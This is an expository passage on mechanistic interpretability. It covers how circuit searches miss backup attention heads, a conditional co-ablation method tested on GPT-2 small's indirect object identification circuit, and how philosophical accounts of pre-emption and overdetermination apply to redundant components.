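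Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analysed how different circuit searches handle such OR gates. A search that deletes connections one by one, leaving out any whose deletion changes nothing, drops one of the gate's two inputs and then has to keep the other. Linear scores find neither input, while denoising, which puts clean activations into the contrasting run, finds both because it starts from A = B = 0, where each derivative is 1. Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search and assign a connection to an OR gate if only denoising finds it. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function. The method works only if the two searches use comparable thresholds; otherwise some ordinary additive connections are misclassified.

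Denoising can also miss backup components. It works here because B outputs 1 in the clean run and the rest of the model ignores it. If B instead outputs 0 whenever A is present, patching its clean activation into the other run adds nothing. Finding that kind of backup requires removing A and letting B's output change in response.

### What the intact model can't show

Gong and colleagues prove that a whole class of scores must fail on a perfectly dormant backup. Their argument compares B with an irrelevant component C, which also outputs 1 but which nothing later reads:

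| Measurement | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative of y, A present | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation, A present | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation, A removed | −1 | 0 |

Any score computed from only the first three rows gives B and C the same value. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't distinguish B from C if A is active on every prompt.

The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so measurements that relate two components can still reveal a backup. In this example, the mixed second derivative of y is −1 for A and B but 0 for A and C, although a backup that switches on sharply would also have a mixed derivative near zero. One can also look for components that resemble the primary, for instance in what they attend to. Both methods use only the intact model.

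### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues propose measures the last row of the table directly. It starts from a primary set that the researcher supplies:

1. Ablate each candidate alone in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
3. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set and record the *further* change.
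4. Rank the candidates by how much larger the change in step 3 is than the change in step 1.

This takes two forward passes per candidate for each prompt and no gradients.

With two components, the comparison isolates their interaction. Write L for the metric in the intact model and L_A, L_B and L_AB for the metric after ablating A, B or both. Then

(effect of B with A removed) − (effect of B with A present)
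= (L_AB − L_A) − (L_B − L)
= (L_AB − L) − (L_A − L) − (L_B − L).

The last line is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. It is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1 in the OR example and 0 for the irrelevant component.

When the primary set has more than one component, the difference is the sum of the interactions between the candidate and every nonempty subset of that set. This matters when three components can each do the job alone. Removing any two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing the third after the other two still gives a difference of −1.

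For the ranking, Gong and colleagues reduce each change in the logits to its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities. The score is how much this variance grows once the primary is removed, which is not quite the same as the interaction. A head whose effect on the right answer flips from +0.5 to −0.5 has an interaction of −1 but no growth. The score also misses a counterweight that stops opposing once the primary is gone, because its ablation effect shrinks to zero and it ranks near the bottom.

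### The test on GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested the method on indirect object identification. They used the three name movers as the primary set and checked whether the method found the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified. The test used zero ablation and four samples of 96 prompts.

In the intact model, the margin between the two names' logits averaged 2.57, and the three name movers directly contributed 2.52 of it. Removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 0.72, which is larger than the sum of their separate effects, 0.58. About half the margin remained after all eleven heads were removed, so the circuit is far from a pure OR gate.

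The backups weren't fully dormant in the intact model either. Their combined direct contribution was 0.57 before the removal and 1.68 after it. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from outside the backup group, presumably in part from the negative name movers, which have less to suppress after the removal.

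The main result is how well different scores separate the eight backups from the other 133 heads. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance:

| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
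| Real ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The last entry is conditional co-ablation. The columns differ far more than the rows, so nearly all the benefit comes from comparing the two states, and a gradient is almost as good as an ablation for this. The OR example shows why, since y equals B once A is 0 and the linear score is then exact. The gradient version is also much faster. Attribution patching needs two forward and two backward passes per prompt to make the comparison, whereas co-ablation needs 283 forward passes for the 141 candidates.

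Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and six were among the top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be unlisted backups. The labels also favour this kind of score, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. To check this, Gong and colleagues assembled a second reference set without removing anything. It consisted of five heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little in the intact model. Co-ablation identified these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

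Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers requires only the intact model, yet it identified the backups with a surprisingly high AUC of 0.93. Part of that score comes from depth, since all the backups are in layers 9 to 11. Among heads in those layers, the AUC fell to 0.78, while co-ablation still reached 0.91.

### Controls and other models

Any damaging ablation might make late heads more important, so Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that most closely matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40, below chance, so the ranking evidently depends on which heads are removed. The ranking still works well with an incomplete primary set, with an AUC of 0.94 when only one name mover is removed, but adding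 four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

Normalization doesn't explain the result. Holding its scale factors at their clean values raised the AUC to 0.983 by removing much of the apparent growth in other heads.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads contribute to self-repair. With the name movers ablated, they froze eight heads at their clean outputs so that those heads couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57 when the frozen heads were the documented backups, 0.90 for co-ablation's top eight and 0.27 for random heads. It fell most, by 1.36, for GradDrop's top eight, which included none of the documented backups, possibly because a frozen counterweight keeps opposing the name after the support for that name has gone. The test shows that a head's response matters, but not that the head is a backup.

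A stricter test compared the margin left after removing the name movers and co-ablation's top eight heads with the margin left after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two margins differed by 0.99 on average, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads.

Evidence from other models is positive but less specific. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and then ten more heads selected by each method, and measured how much worse the models became at continuing a repeated sequence. Removing the heads selected by co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. Heads selected by GradDrop on the intact model averaged 6.9 times the damage of random ones. Removing any head that matters for the task can do damage, whether or not it is a backup, so the test can't show whether co-ablation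 is better at finding backups.

The method also depends on knowing the primary set, and Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem. In the OR example, neither single ablations nor linear scores would identify A as the starting point. One option is to use a circuit found by another search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. After finding circuits for whether a noun refers to something living, the researchers removed each circuit's connections and ran the same gradient-based search on the remainder. In all four models, the search found almost nothing that could do the task. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit, though the paper notes that the search could have missed redundancy spread over many connections.

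### Dormant backups and constant counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backups that an ablation recruits, whereas Ahmad and colleagues argue that the heads responding in this same circuit are counterweights, whose constant opposition the ablation releases. The two descriptions are compatible, because a counterweight can look dormant in the clean run. B in the OR example is such a counterweight. Its contribution to the output is 1 − A, which is zero at first and rises linearly as A falls.

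The accounts conflict only over a backup that switches on at some threshold, which a complete removal can't reveal. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers' output in steps and measured how much the margin fell when they then ablated a backup:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Further fall from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
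| 100% | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, which favours a constant coupling. With a sharp switch at the halfway point, nearly the whole rise would fall between 25% and 75%. As with the affine law, though, averaging over eight heads and many prompts could hide thresholds that vary across them.

The backup head L10H6 didn't measurably respond when Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names, but its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. The head could be a switch, or it could respond in proportion to a signal that the exchange leaves in place.

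Removing 5% or 10% of the name movers' output and recording L10H6's response separately on each prompt would help show whether L10H6 is a counterweight or a switch. It is a counterweight if its response rises immediately in proportion to the amount removed, and a switch if it doesn't respond on any prompt until much more of the output is gone.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

By the everyday *but for* test, also used in law, something causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the backups would have produced the right name anyway, this test suggests that the name movers hardly mattered.

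Philosophers have long known that this test fails when there is a backup. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw was the cause, even though Billy's would have shattered the bottle without it. This is pre-emption: one process produces the effect and prevents another from producing it. In overdetermination, both processes run to completion and each is enough to produce the effect, as when both rocks hit the bottle at the same time.

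Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, brought this distinction to interpretability and classified backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) may be a closer parallel than the rocks. Two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second doesn't shoot after seeing the first pull the trigger. Similarly, most backup name movers attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it.

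According to the encyclopedia, David Lewis solved this by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-flight depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has given up. A transformer has a similar chain. A name mover's contribution to the residual stream depends on the name mover. After the last attention layer, the prediction depends on that contribution, because no backup head can still respond. This last dependence is roughly the direct effect.

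Chains of dependence create another problem. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. Surviving depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, so the boulder would count as a cause of the hiker's survival. But the boulder both endangers the hiker and prompts the ducking, and these effects cancel, much like the paths of a component with a total effect of zero.

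Halpern's definition avoids this. Roughly, an event X caused an outcome if both happened and, with some set of other variables held at their *actual* values, changing X would have prevented the outcome. X must also contain nothing superfluous. Suzy's throw is a cause because Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle survives without her throw. The boulder isn't a cause of the hiker's survival, because the hiker survives without it whatever else is held fixed.

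Interpretability researchers already do this when they hold later components at their clean outputs. The measurements by Gong and colleagues show how much the answer depends on what one holds fixed:

| What happens to other heads when the name movers are removed | Fall in the margin of 2.57 |
|---|---|
| All respond freely | 0.28 |
| The eight backups keep their clean outputs | 0.85 |
| All later components keep their clean outputs | about 2.5 |
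| The eight backups are removed too | 1.30 |

In the third row, the average margin is close to zero. On any prompt where it falls below zero, some or all of the name movers caused (in Halpern's sense) the model to prefer the right name, even though the model would have preferred it without them. The last row doesn't test for causation in this sense, because removing the backups gives them values they didn't actually have, which Halpern's definition doesn't allow. Co-ablation is therefore evidence about what a backup would do, not about what produced this particular answer.

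Overdetermination is harder to judge. In the OR example, removing either A or B while the other keeps its actual value changes nothing. Only the pair passes Halpern's test, so each component is part of a cause but not a cause by itself. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions a different definition, by Sander Beckers, on which a cause is a necessary member of a set that suffices for the outcome. A and B would then each be a cause, since each suffices alone. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose discarding the information about whether the outcome occurred and asking whether the supposed cause would bring it about, which resembles denoising more than ablation. Lewis thought such cases make poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. Even the terms are contested, so Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination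 in Formal Theories of Causality*, set out to define them without assuming any particular theory of causation.

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers can find components more easily under pre-emption than under overdetermination, because ablating the components already known may reveal the next ones, whereas in the second case there is no hint of where to look. Mueller also expects simple ablations to find the pre-empting component itself, but they can do so only if its backup is incomplete. For example, ablating the name movers had little effect, and Wang and colleagues found them through their direct effects instead.

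As remedies, Mueller proposes ablating combinations of components, using more varied prompts, and injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. An injection can reveal an inactive backup that denoising misses, but it can also make a component do something it never does on real text.

It remains unclear how common overdetermination is. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a detectable effect. Chen and colleagues' OR gates nonetheless suggest that redundancy is a regular feature of circuits. Mueller cautions that some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others. If so, a method that fails to detect redundant components would consistently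 miss those kinds of information, making its results biased as well as incomplete.
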